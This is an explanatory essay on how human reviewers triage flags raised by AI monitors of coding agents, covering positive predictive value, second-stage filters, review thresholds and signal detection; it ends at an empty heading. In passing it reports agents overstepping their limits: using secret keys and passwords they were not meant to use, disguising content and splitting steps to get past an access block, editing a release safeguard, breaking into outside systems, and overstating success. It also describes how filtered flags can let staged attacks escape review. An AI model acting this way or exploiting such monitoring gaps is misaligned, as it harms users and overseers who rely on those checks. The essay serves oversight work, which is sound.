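# Helping human reviewers interpret flags from AI monitoring systems

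## How AI monitors send flags to human reviewers

AI companies use automated monitors to check the work of their AI agents, and people review a small part of what the monitors flag. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by editing files, running commands, looking things up and sending messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. A monitor is a separate system, usually another language model, that reads the record of this work and raises a flag if the work looks suspicious. A person may then have to work out whether the agent did anything wrong.

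This kind of monitoring is part of AI control. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* defines control as having safety measures that models cannot get around, so that people stay safe even if their models are secretly working against them.

A transcript, which engineers often call a trajectory, is the full record of an agent's task: the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, each action it took and the result. An attack is an action by which an agent deliberately works against the people it serves, and a flag is a monitor's report that a transcript may contain one. Deleting files to cover its tracks would be an attack, while deleting the wrong files through carelessness would be a mistake, however serious. The two can look much the same in a transcript, which is a large part of why people need to review flags. Reviewers read flagged transcripts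 and decide what to do about them. This work is called triage, and it involves choosing which flags to open, in what order and for how long, and which to escalate, or pass on for full investigation.

The share of flags that are real attacks, known as the positive predictive value, depends on three rates. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that contain an attack. Sensitivity is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 91% for one monitor on 187 artificial transcripts with subtle attacks written into them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, not the share of flags that are false. If attacks are rare enough, nearly all of a monitor's flags can be false even when it flags only one harmless transcript in a hundred.

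### A transcript's path through Anthropic's pipeline

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks the coding agent Claude Code to fix a failing program. Halfway through, the agent finds a password that the engineer never meant it to use, and uses it. This example is invented, but Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did similar things on very rare occasions.

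For more than nine in ten employees, a monitor checks a sample of the edits and commands that their agents make, along with everything that led up to each one. In February this monitor, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, produced on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second model then discards flags that match common sources of false positives. If borrowed passwords are among those sources, it discards the flag on the engineer's transcript, and no person sees it. Otherwise, a tool summarises the transcript, and a researcher who specialises in AI control reads the summaries along with about 20 transcripts a week.

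Twenty out of 10,000 is one in 500, so a company can truthfully say that people review its monitor's flags even if software does nearly all of the sorting. By the time a researcher reads anything, two models have evaluated it and a third has usually rewritten it.

In real use, neither the monitor nor the staff had found any action that would contribute significantly to the dangers Anthropic was assessing, which included sabotaged safety research, hidden weaknesses in code and a model copying itself out of the company. None of the weekly flags was therefore a known attack. The number of actual attacks was probably also zero or close to it, but this is less certain because a researcher had read only a small fraction of the flags in full, and Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter behind it.

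Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the limited release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, described a rebuilt pipeline with two monitors running in parallel. One read only what the agent wrote and flagged 1.2% of the traffic it checked. The other also read the agent's instructions and flagged 1%. Since almost all of this traffic is harmless, these percentages are rough estimates of the false positive rate. However, they count single exchanges, and a long task contains many, so the share of transcripts with at least one flag must be higher.

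A second-stage filter removes 95% of the flags raised by the monitor that reads both instructions and output. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the monitor flags about 1,000 and the filter leaves about 50. A summarising tool ranks the remaining flags and gives a researcher around 30 summaries a week. Across the whole pipeline, researchers read about 50 transcripts by hand each week. If there were still 10,000 flags a week, as in February, a filter this strong would leave about 500, and researchers would read about one in ten of them. This is only a rough estimate because the February figure came from an older monitor.

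Anthropic ran a small test of the filter. Staff mixed five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's real traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. Five cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the filter misses attacks, but they show that an attack can trigger the monitor and still never reach a human reviewer.

In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the second-stage filter forwarded neither, probably because Anthropic had focused it on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The deletions were mistakes, so the filter was right by the definition of an attack given above, but Anthropic still wanted to see them.

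If the engineer's transcript reaches a researcher and looks troubling, the researcher reports it on the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. They may undo what the agent did, search for similar cases, block a repetition or change how the next model is trained. Large teams work on major, recurring problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating at the task. Rare failures with no clear path to serious harm get less effort. Anthropic had not measured how well these investigations recognise a model that is working against the company, but it expected them to catch blatant cases more reliably than subtle ones.

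Anthropic's next full risk report, published in August 2026, described the same arrangement. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the 186-page document on ai.rud.is, a second stage still filters out false positives and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for manual review. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest agents. Monitoring more traffic produces more flags unless the monitors also become more precise, so if people keep reviewing about 50 transcripts a week, they will read a smaller share of what is flagged.

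Serious cases can be very rare among flags, as a one-off search at Anthropic illustrates. In 2026 the company discovered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for more, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This first pass flagged 9.2 million, a little under 2%. Claude, rather than a human team, then reviewed all 9.2 million. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprised seven test runs, or about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts. The ratio is so extreme because the first pass was crude, and plenty of innocent work involves a web address. A purpose-built monitor should do far better. The count also relies on Claude's own review of the flagged transcripts.

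### OpenAI's severity levels

OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported in March that a monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. If a session looks suspicious, the monitor assigns it a category and severity level and alerts the staff who investigate. Over five months, the monitor had covered tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from employees deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation had triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for signs such as coherent scheming.

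A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. The two figures measure different things, and their similarity may be a coincidence, but it may also reflect how many cases a small team of specialists can investigate properly.

In an OpenAI case typical of what reviewers find, an agent tried several ways around an "Access is denied" message. It disguised suspicious content and split the job into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It then gave up on this and finished the task within the rules. OpenAI traced the attempts to the wording of its own instructions to the agent, which had encouraged them, though they look like an attack on a first reading. It rewrote the instructions, and such incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

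OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more exact figures. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one, while another model simulated the tools' responses. The monitor then graded every result from 0 to 4.

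| Severity | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Lesser misbehaviour, such as overstating success | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |
| 3 or above | Behaviour a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to | 34 flags (0.063%) | 73 flags (0.135%) |
| 4 | Behaviour that forms part of a broader plan against the user's interests | none | none |

For GPT-6 Astra, 13.62% is about 7,400 tasks, or more than 200 low-level flags for each flag at severity 3. The same monitor on the same work can therefore flag one task in seven or one in 1,600, depending on the severity threshold the company sets. For the same reason, Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in tens of millions don't show that either monitor is stricter. Anthropic's figure counts everything the first stage picks up, while OpenAI's counts only what passed a threshold.

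The severity-3 examples that OpenAI published are real cases of overreach. In one, an employee asked the agent to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and the agent took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the agent ran into a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code and edited the safeguard to allow an exception. Any sensible company would want to know about both cases, but neither was an attack in the sense defined above, because the agent went too far while trying to do what the user had asked.

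Whether a flag is false therefore depends on the question. Many of these flags are true if the question is whether the agent overstepped, but nearly all of them, and perhaps all, are false if the question is whether it was working against its users. Severity 4 is the level closest to an attack, and only false positives and artificial tests have ever triggered it. (The March account mentions no real conversation at that level, so either the false positives came later or OpenAI had already set them aside.) Every severity-4 alert from real traffic has been false so far, yet this is the kind of alert that would be most dangerous for OpenAI to ignore.

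### What an alert contains

Until September, OpenAI's own staff reviewed the flags from its monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that, with GPT-6 Astra, the company had extended this monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools. A software firm that builds a product on Astra can now receive alerts about its agents for its own staff to review.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes the alerts they receive. The first message contains only an identification number, which the developer's software uses to retrieve the alert. The alert names the type of concern and may include a reason, but the reason describes that type of concern in general, not the particular case. Two identifiers let the developer find the affected work in its own records. Another field records whether OpenAI registered a block on the request, but a registered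 block does not confirm that the agent stopped. The monitor works after the fact, so the agent may already have finished whatever caused the concern.

The fields in the guide include neither a probability nor a count of how earlier alerts in the same category turned out. OpenAI does warn developers that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, that it does not establish that the agent disobeyed, and that monitoring can flag legitimate activity. It sensibly tells developers to halt further actions after a block, keep the records, and have the person responsible for the task compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

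A developer who receives an alert about a transfer of sensitive data can check the records to learn what the agent sent and where. But the alert doesn't show whether one such alert in two is justified or one in two thousand, so the developer doesn't know how worried to be before checking. A specialist at Anthropic who reads 50 transcripts a week will form some impression of the odds, accurate or not. A developer who sees one alert in three months has no basis for an estimate, but still has to decide whether the alert is urgent enough to wake a colleague.

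### The argument for better displays

Designers might help reviewers interpret flags by showing them how often flags are real. They could print this rate, called the positive predictive value, next to each flag. They could also state it in whole numbers of cases, as in "9 of 10,009 flags", or draw it as a grid of coloured symbols.

1. Most flags are false.
2. Reviewers misjudge this, either because they believe a flag too readily or because they have stopped taking flags seriously.
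3. A better format corrects the judgment.
4. Reviewers with a corrected judgment do better triage: they open the right flags, spend their time well and escalate the cases that matter.

All four conditions have to hold. If reviewers already know how rare attacks are, they learn nothing new from the display. If a format improves their estimates but they still open and close the same flags as before, the company's results don't change.

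The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI strongly support the first premise, as long as "real" means a deliberate attack. If a display counted every kind of overreach as real, the number would be much higher, so any figure beside a flag needs a note explaining what was counted.

The companies have published little on the second premise. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty material in use longer than it should have been, and the company is tightening its criteria for dismissal. This is direct evidence that reviewers misjudge flags, and wrongly dismissing a flag is more dangerous than wrongly accepting one. However, those flags concerned the practice tasks Anthropic uses to train its models, where faults were common. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, the company flagged more than a tenth of the tasks in use and reinstated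 them only after repairs. Reviewers may respond differently to flags about rare attacks. Anthropic suspects that its employees approve agents' commands too casually because hardly any turn out to be malicious, which hints that rarity makes people less careful. Neither observation measures what a reviewer believes about a flag.

The third premise is a claim about how people understand numbers, and psychologists have tested it mostly on medical results. The fourth is the biggest assumption. If reviewers are told that 999 flags in 1,000 are false, one may read each transcript more calmly and escalate only when the evidence is strong, while another may take the figure as a reason to stop reading.

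## Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are real

The first premise of the argument for better displays is that most flags are false, which follows from arithmetic. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain an attack. The monitor flags 9 of those 10, along with 1% of the harmless transcripts, or about 10,000. Reviewers therefore face about 10,009 flags, of which 9 are real, or 1 in 1,112.

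This is a decent monitor that catches 90% of attacks and flags only 1% of harmless transcripts. Nearly all of its flags are still false, because harmless transcripts outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one, and 1% of the harmless transcripts is far more than 90% of the attacks.

The general formula follows from the same counts. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Out of N transcripts, Nb contain an attack, and the monitor flags sNb of them. The other N(1 − b) are harmless, and it flags fN(1 − b) of those. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the number of real flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

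PPV = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

With b = 0.00001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the PPV is about 0.0009, or 0.09%.

Odds give the same answer more quickly. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a given transcript contains an attack are 1 to 99,999. The monitor is 90 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless transcript (0.9 divided by 0.01), so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 1,111. Although the flag is strong evidence of an attack, it is still almost certainly false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly points out that even when a detection system is good, the user who set off the alarm may be more likely to be an ordinary user than a hacker.

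### Which improvements raise the share

If the company's engineers raise the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 99%, the PPV rises from 1 in 1,112 to 1 in 1,011, a change no reviewer would notice. Even a monitor that caught every attack would only reach 1 in 1,001. If the engineers instead halve the false positive rate to 0.5%, about 5,000 false flags remain and the PPV nearly doubles, to 1 in 557.

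The difference comes from how much room each rate has to improve. Sensitivity is already 90% and can rise by only a ninth, while the false positive rate could in principle fall a thousandfold. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, or one false flag per 111,000 harmless transcripts. Higher sensitivity is still useful because it might catch the tenth attack, but it does almost nothing to raise the share of flags that are real.

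A second-stage filter is one way to raise the share of flags that are real. Suppose the company adds one that discards 95% of the false flags, as Anthropic's does, and that it also discards one of the nine attacks. The queue then holds 8 attacks and 500 false flags, so about 1 flag in 64 is real. However, the two stages together catch 80% of attacks, down from 90% for the first stage alone, so a second attack never reaches a reviewer.

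The filter's task is harder than the monitor's, because it has to separate attacks from harmless transcripts that another model has already mistaken for attacks. If the filter is a similar model that makes similar mistakes, it will tend to keep the same false flags. A company therefore needs to measure the filter on flagged transcripts, because a good score on ordinary traffic would be weak evidence that it can remove false flags.

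### Axelsson's argument in computer security

Security engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents to monitor. An intrusion detection system searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in, much as a monitor reads transcripts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the formula to an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The site's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about 20 of the day's million records belong to an intrusion.

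Axelsson first assumed that the site had a detector that never misses and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000. About 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the sensitivity to a more realistic 70% reduced that share only to 58%. He then raised the false alarm rate to one in 1,000. Counting records in groups of ten, as he did, this gives about 100 false alarms a day, which one officer might just manage to read. But at most 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care anymore when one went off.

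He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what such a system can do, and that engineers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to catch. With 100,000 harmless events and two intrusions, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms. He found that several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement. At those rates, between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would be real. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to his requirement, though he doubted that the tests reflected normal use.

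The same formula applies to AI monitors, but it needs different inputs. Axelsson admitted that his were subjective. His guess of two intrusions a day is high for AI monitoring, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported a confirmed attack from its staff's everyday use of agents.

He also had trouble deciding what to count, as AI companies do. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless exchanges and a task consists of 50 exchanges, about 39% of harmless tasks would have at least one flag if the flags fell independently. Flags probably cluster, so the true share would be lower. Still, PPV per exchange and PPV per task can differ greatly, and reviewers need the one that matches what they are about to review, whether a single exchange or a whole task.

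Security teams have since shown that a high PPV is possible. Roelofs (2024) combined many weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and the resulting model identified all 592 attacks with 2 false positives, a PPV of 99.7%. But companies that monitor AI agents don't have hundreds of known attacks to test a filter against, so they have to write their own and hope that real ones would look similar.

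### Why monitors look better in tests

Published tests of AI monitors suggest a much higher PPV than the invented company's, because researchers fill the test sets with misbehaviour. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran three monitors on two collections of agent transcripts and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. They regard this as a serious burden on reviewers, although 271 of the 510 alarms in their main test (53%) were genuine.

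*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehaviour. At that 50% base rate, the invented company's monitor would have a PPV of 98.9%. On the company's own traffic, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, its PPV is 0.09%. Sensitivity and false positive rate can carry over from a test to real use if the transcripts are similar enough, but PPV can carry over only if the base rate is also the same.

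Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model to recognise insecure code. On new examples of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, and it flagged only 3% of harmless code. About 97% of such a monitor's flags would be real in a test where half the transcripts were attacks, but only about 1 in 3,000 would be if there were ten attacks in a million transcripts. As a side effect of the training, the model missed 86% of cases where code exploited loopholes in the task. A sensitivity figure therefore applies only to the kind of attack tested, and a company that uses it in the formula for another kind may get a result that is far off.

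Across the 22 models, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation was moderate (−0.54), so a few models did well on both measures. But a company that chooses its monitor by miss rate alone will probably get a lower PPV.

Yan and colleagues found that raising the score needed to trigger a flag did not work well in their tests, because genuine and false alarms got similar scores and a stricter cutoff would have thrown out both. They trained a separate model to put the flags most likely to be false at the front of the review queue. About 23 of the first 27 were false, compared with 12 when they used the monitors' own scores. In the invented company's queue, 27 flags drawn at random would very probably all be false, and the difficulty is finding the 9 real flags in the whole queue.

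### Two large searches at Anthropic

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had a far lower PPV than the invented monitor, partly because its first stage looked only for signs of internet access. The real cases were the seven test runs behind the four incidents. If each run counts as one transcript, the base rate was 1 in 69 million, and the PPV of the first stage was 1 in 1.3 million.

A transcript flagged by the first stage was therefore about 52 times as likely to be one of the seven as a transcript picked at random. This is the most a screen that flags 1.9% of transcripts can achieve, even if it catches every target. Similarly, a monitor that flags 1% of transcripts can raise the share of attacks at most a hundredfold, so reviewers can calculate an upper limit on the PPV from the base rate and the flag rate without estimating sensitivity.

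An earlier and narrower scan had a much higher share. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, or six runs, about 1 in 23,500. That is nearly 3,000 times the share in the wider search. The base rate depends heavily on which transcripts go into the pool, so one company-wide PPV would be much too low for flags from risky tests and too high for flags from routine work. (The July scan also missed a batch of transcripts with internet access, and the fourth incident was among them.)

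The second search looked for people misusing a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its answers. A setting had switched off both the blocking and the record-keeping. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors wrote, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

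Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations whose content could be used for good or harm.

This screen raised roughly one flag per 111,000 exchanges. False flags would have to be about that rare for half of the invented company's flags to be real, though the comparison is loose because a transcript may contain many exchanges. Even at this low rate, staff found no real case among the flags they read. Either such misuse was extremely rare or the screen missed it, and we can't tell which from the number of flags.

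About 95% of the flags also had an innocent explanation that depended on who wrote the text rather than on its content. Security staff call such alerts benign triggers, meaning that the system correctly detected what it looks for but the activity was permitted. Yang, Chen and colleagues drew the same distinction in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study of alerts at a working security centre. A company can therefore sometimes raise the PPV of its AI flags by telling the monitor which traffic comes from tests.

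### Nobody knows the base rate

The invented company's rate of ten attacks in a million transcripts is an assumption. The most serious objection to quoting a PPV for AI monitors is that it has to rest on an assumption like this. Doctors who screen for a disease can usually look up how common it is, but there is no such figure for how often AI agents attack the people they work for.

The rate of harmful behavior can also change with each new model. Anthropic built a simulated version of one of its incidents, an exercise that Claude could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The exercise was built to tempt the models, so these figures don't show how often they cause harm in ordinary work, but they do show how much the rate can differ between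 models in the same situation. Harmful behavior can also become common more suddenly than a disease usually does, because every copy of a model runs on the same weights. If a new release is inclined to attack under some condition, it may do so wherever that condition arises.

PPV also depends on what counts as an attack. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had said it believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September the company had decided that this reasoning was biased and that the behaviour was misaligned. Even so, Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise they had been given, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. Someone who reserves "attack" for deliberate work against the people an agent serves might therefore count none of the seven runs. Depending on the definition, the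 same search has a PPV of 1 in 1.3 million or zero.

Anthropic's August risk report defines misalignment as a property of the model's internal computation, which makes counting even harder. In a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it adds that "Misaligned computation need not be observable." A transcript could then look entirely harmless and still count as misaligned, so reading transcripts would not reveal the base rate of misalignment in this sense. Companies can avoid this problem by counting only harmful actions, but they then leave out anything the model was inclined to do but didn't.

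Sensitivity is uncertain for a related reason. Anthropic ran its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, on the transcripts of its incidents. They would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

One response is to calculate the PPV for a range of base rates. In the table, the invented monitor and filter stay the same and only the number of attacks changes.

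| Attacks per million transcripts | Share of the monitor's flags that are real | Share still real after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11,112 | 1 in 626 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,112 | 1 in 64 |
| 100 | 1 in 112 | 1 in 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 6 in 10 |
| 10,000 | nearly 1 in 2 | more than 9 in 10 |

The premise that most flags are false holds up well for the monitor alone, where it fails only if more than about one transcript in 91 contains an attack. Axelsson remarked that a site where intrusions made up 30% of activity would have a serious problem regardless of its alarms. A company whose agents attacked it once in every 91 tasks would be in a similar position. The premise is less secure after the filter, where it fails at about one attack in 1,600 transcripts.

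But the table is little help to a designer who wants to print a number beside each flag, because the right-hand column ranges from 1 in 626 to more than nine in ten and nobody can say with confidence which row applies.

### What a long run of false flags can prove

A company can also measure the PPV directly, without knowing the base rate, by having reviewers read a sample of flags and count how many are real. If none in the sample are real, it is hard to say what the PPV is, because a PPV of exactly zero would mean that no flag could ever be real.

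Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has had a complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n. This is because, if the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no complications in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the risk were any higher, at least one patient would probably have had a complication.

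Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, or 2,600 a year. If all of these had been flagged and none was an attack, the researchers could be 95% confident that the PPV was below about 0.12%, or 1 in 867.

For the invented company, such a year would rule out a base rate of ten attacks in a million transcripts only if the filter were in place. Without it, flags have a PPV of 0.09%, which is under the limit. A random sample of 2,600 would contain two or three attacks on average, but about one time in ten it would contain none. With the filter, 1 in 64 flags would be real, so the reviewers should have found about 41 attacks. If they found none, solving the formula for the base rate gives less than about one attack in 1.4 million transcripts, provided that the two stages catch 80% of attacks.

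This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they read and that the flags they read are a random sample. The first assumption is doubtful, because reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some correct flags on training tasks. If reviewers recognise only half of the attacks, the limit doubles to about 0.23%. The second assumption fails if reviewers read the highest-ranked flags first. Their result then applies only to those flags, and they can extend it to the rest only if they trust the ranking.

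The rate also has to stay constant over the year, but Anthropic's staff used several generations of Claude in 2026. If reviewers restart the count with each new model, they have read only 300 flags after six weeks and can say only that the PPV is probably below 1%. This upper limit is highest just after a release, when the company knows least about the model.

The 95% upper limit is close to the highest PPV that fits the evidence, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who use the limit to be cautious can go wrong when they feed it into later calculations. For example, a manager who plans staffing around a PPV of 0.12% is planning for nearly the worst case rather than the expected one. The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it on the reviews.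 But even priors meant to assume nothing can give different results. After 2,600 false flags and no real ones, one standard prior gives a best estimate of 1 in 2,602 and another gives 1 in 5,202.

Winkler and colleagues prefer that people base the prior on what they know and state openly that they have done so. A surgeon might use the complication rate of a similar operation. A prior for AI attacks would have to come from staged tests, past incidents and theories about how training shapes a model's aims. Researchers disagree about all of these, so two careful people could read the same 2,600 flags and still assign different probabilities that the next one is real.

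## When a flag deserves a reviewer's time

Whether a reviewer should open a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be real, how much time the review takes, and how much harm it could prevent. A flag that is almost certainly false can still be worth reading if the review is short and the possible harm is serious. Similarly, homeowners insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down because the premium is small and the loss would be large.

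A better estimate of that probability helps with some of the choices in triage and does nothing for others.

### The threshold for opening a flag

Let p be the probability that a flag is real, which equals the PPV if the reviewer knows nothing else about it. Let c be the cost of a review, d the chance that the reviewer recognises an attack when reading one, and B the harm that the company averts by catching it. Opening the flag costs c for certain. It averts B only if the flag is real and the reviewer recognises the attack, so the expected benefit is pdB. Opening pays if pdB is greater than c, which means

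p > c / (dB)

With c = $100, d = 0.8 and B = $1 million, the threshold is 1 in 8,000. One in 1,112 flags from the invented company's monitor is real, which is about seven times the threshold. Opening a flag costs $100 and averts about $719 of expected harm, so the reviewer should open each one even though any given flag is almost certainly false.

Pauker and Kassirer developed this kind of rule for medicine. In their model, as *The threshold model revisited* explains, a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking figures that software has read from documents. Review is worthwhile only if the probability of an error exceeds c/B plus the probability that an error remains after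 review, where c is the cost of review and B is the loss from an error. If the reviewer catches a share d of errors and introduces none, the threshold becomes c/(dB).

B is the least certain input. If it were $100,000, the threshold would be 1 in 800 and the same flags would not be worth opening. They are worth opening only if B is above about $139,000, and nobody can estimate the harm from a hypothetical AI attack that precisely. B also includes only the damage that a review can still prevent, which may be small if the agent has already finished. But one confirmed attack could lead the company to withdraw a model that is running in thousands of other tasks, and B could then be far larger than the damage in the transcript.

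A company that doesn't want to put a price on harm could instead cap the share of attacks that escape review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives a method that keeps missed errors under such a cap while sending as few cases as possible to an expert. But the method relies on the expert always being right, which is a strong assumption when the agent under review may be hiding what it did.

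If every flag has the same probability and the same costs, the threshold means reviewers should open either all 10,009 flags or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gets the same result for reviewing agents' actions when errors don't affect one another. When unreviewed errors lead to further errors, reviewing only some actions can be best, even if the harm from a single action is less than the cost of checking it.

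### The reviewer as a second test

Human review is another test, with its own sensitivity and false positive rate. After the filter, the invented company's queue holds 8 attacks and 500 false flags. Suppose a reviewer reads all 508 and escalates 80% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless cases. On average, the reviewer escalates 6.4 attacks and 10 harmless cases, so 39% of escalations are real attacks, compared with about 1.6% of the original flags. An investigator should take an escalation much more seriously than the reviewer took the original flag.

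The reviewer also closes the flags on 1.6 attacks, so the whole pipeline catches 6.4 of the original 10. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A reviewer who works from a model's summary tends to miss whatever the model left out.

Having a reviewer also changes which flags the company should investigate fully. Suppose a full investigation costs $5,000 and always recognises an attack. Without reviewers, the company should investigate any flag with more than about a 1 in 200 chance of being an attack. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split such a threshold in two when an imperfect test is available. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

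*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both thresholds that include the cost of the test. For a $100 review by the reviewer described above, the thresholds are about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 43. The lower one is twice the earlier 1 in 8,000 because it also counts the cost of investigating false escalations. The company should ignore flags below 1 in 4,000, have a reviewer open those in between, and send anything above 1 in 43 straight to the investigators. Flags at 1 in 1,112 and 1 in 64 both fall in the middle range, so a reviewer should open them first, even though the filter changes how likely they are to be real.

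### Signal detection theory

The reviewer's 80% and 2% depend on how well the reviewer can tell attacks from harmless work and how much evidence they want before escalating. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Engineers developed it for electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to human judgment.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the tradeoff in setting a cutoff with a simplified example about glaucoma, an eye disease. Healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to choose a cutoff, called the criterion. A lower criterion catches more disease but causes more false alarms among healthy people, and a higher one does the reverse. Only a measurement with less overlap between the two groups can reduce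 both kinds of error at once.

For a reviewer, the equivalent of eye pressure is how suspicious a transcript looks. The reviewer who escalates 80% of attacks and 2% of harmless cases is strict, while a more lenient colleague might escalate 95% and 10%. If suspicion levels for attacks and for harmless work follow bell curves of equal width, the two reviewers are equally good at telling them apart, and the lenient one just has a lower criterion for escalating.

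From the filtered queue, the lenient reviewer escalates about 7.6 attacks and 50 false cases, so only 13% of these escalations are real, compared with 39% for the strict reviewer. But the lenient reviewer catches about 1.2 more attacks, worth $1.2 million, while the 40 additional false investigations cost $200,000. With these costs, the lenient reviewer makes better decisions, though a manager who judged the reviewers by the share of their escalations that are real would prefer the strict one.

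The theory also gives the best criterion. It measures evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a transcript like this one would be if it contained an attack than if it were harmless. In the formula that Swets and colleagues give, a reviewer should escalate when this ratio exceeds

(harmless cases / attacks) × (cost of a false escalation / cost of a missed attack)

The best criterion for escalating a flag rises as attacks become rarer and falls as misses become worse relative to false escalations. In the filtered queue, there are 62.5 harmless cases per attack and a miss is 200 times as bad as a false escalation, so the best criterion is about 0.3. The reviewer should therefore escalate even some transcripts that look more like harmless work than like an attack. In the unfiltered queue, which has about 1,111 false flags per attack, the best criterion is 5.6.

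Under the bell-curve assumption, the strict reviewer's criterion is about 5.8 and the lenient reviewer's is about 0.6, so the strict reviewer is almost perfectly suited to the unfiltered queue but far too strict for the filtered one. If a company adds a filter without telling its reviewers, they may keep closing cases that they should now escalate. Displaying the PPV could help by showing reviewers how rare attacks are in their queue, though people may not adjust their criterion correctly when targets are rare. The display also can't make attacks easier to distinguish from harmless work.

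### How long to read

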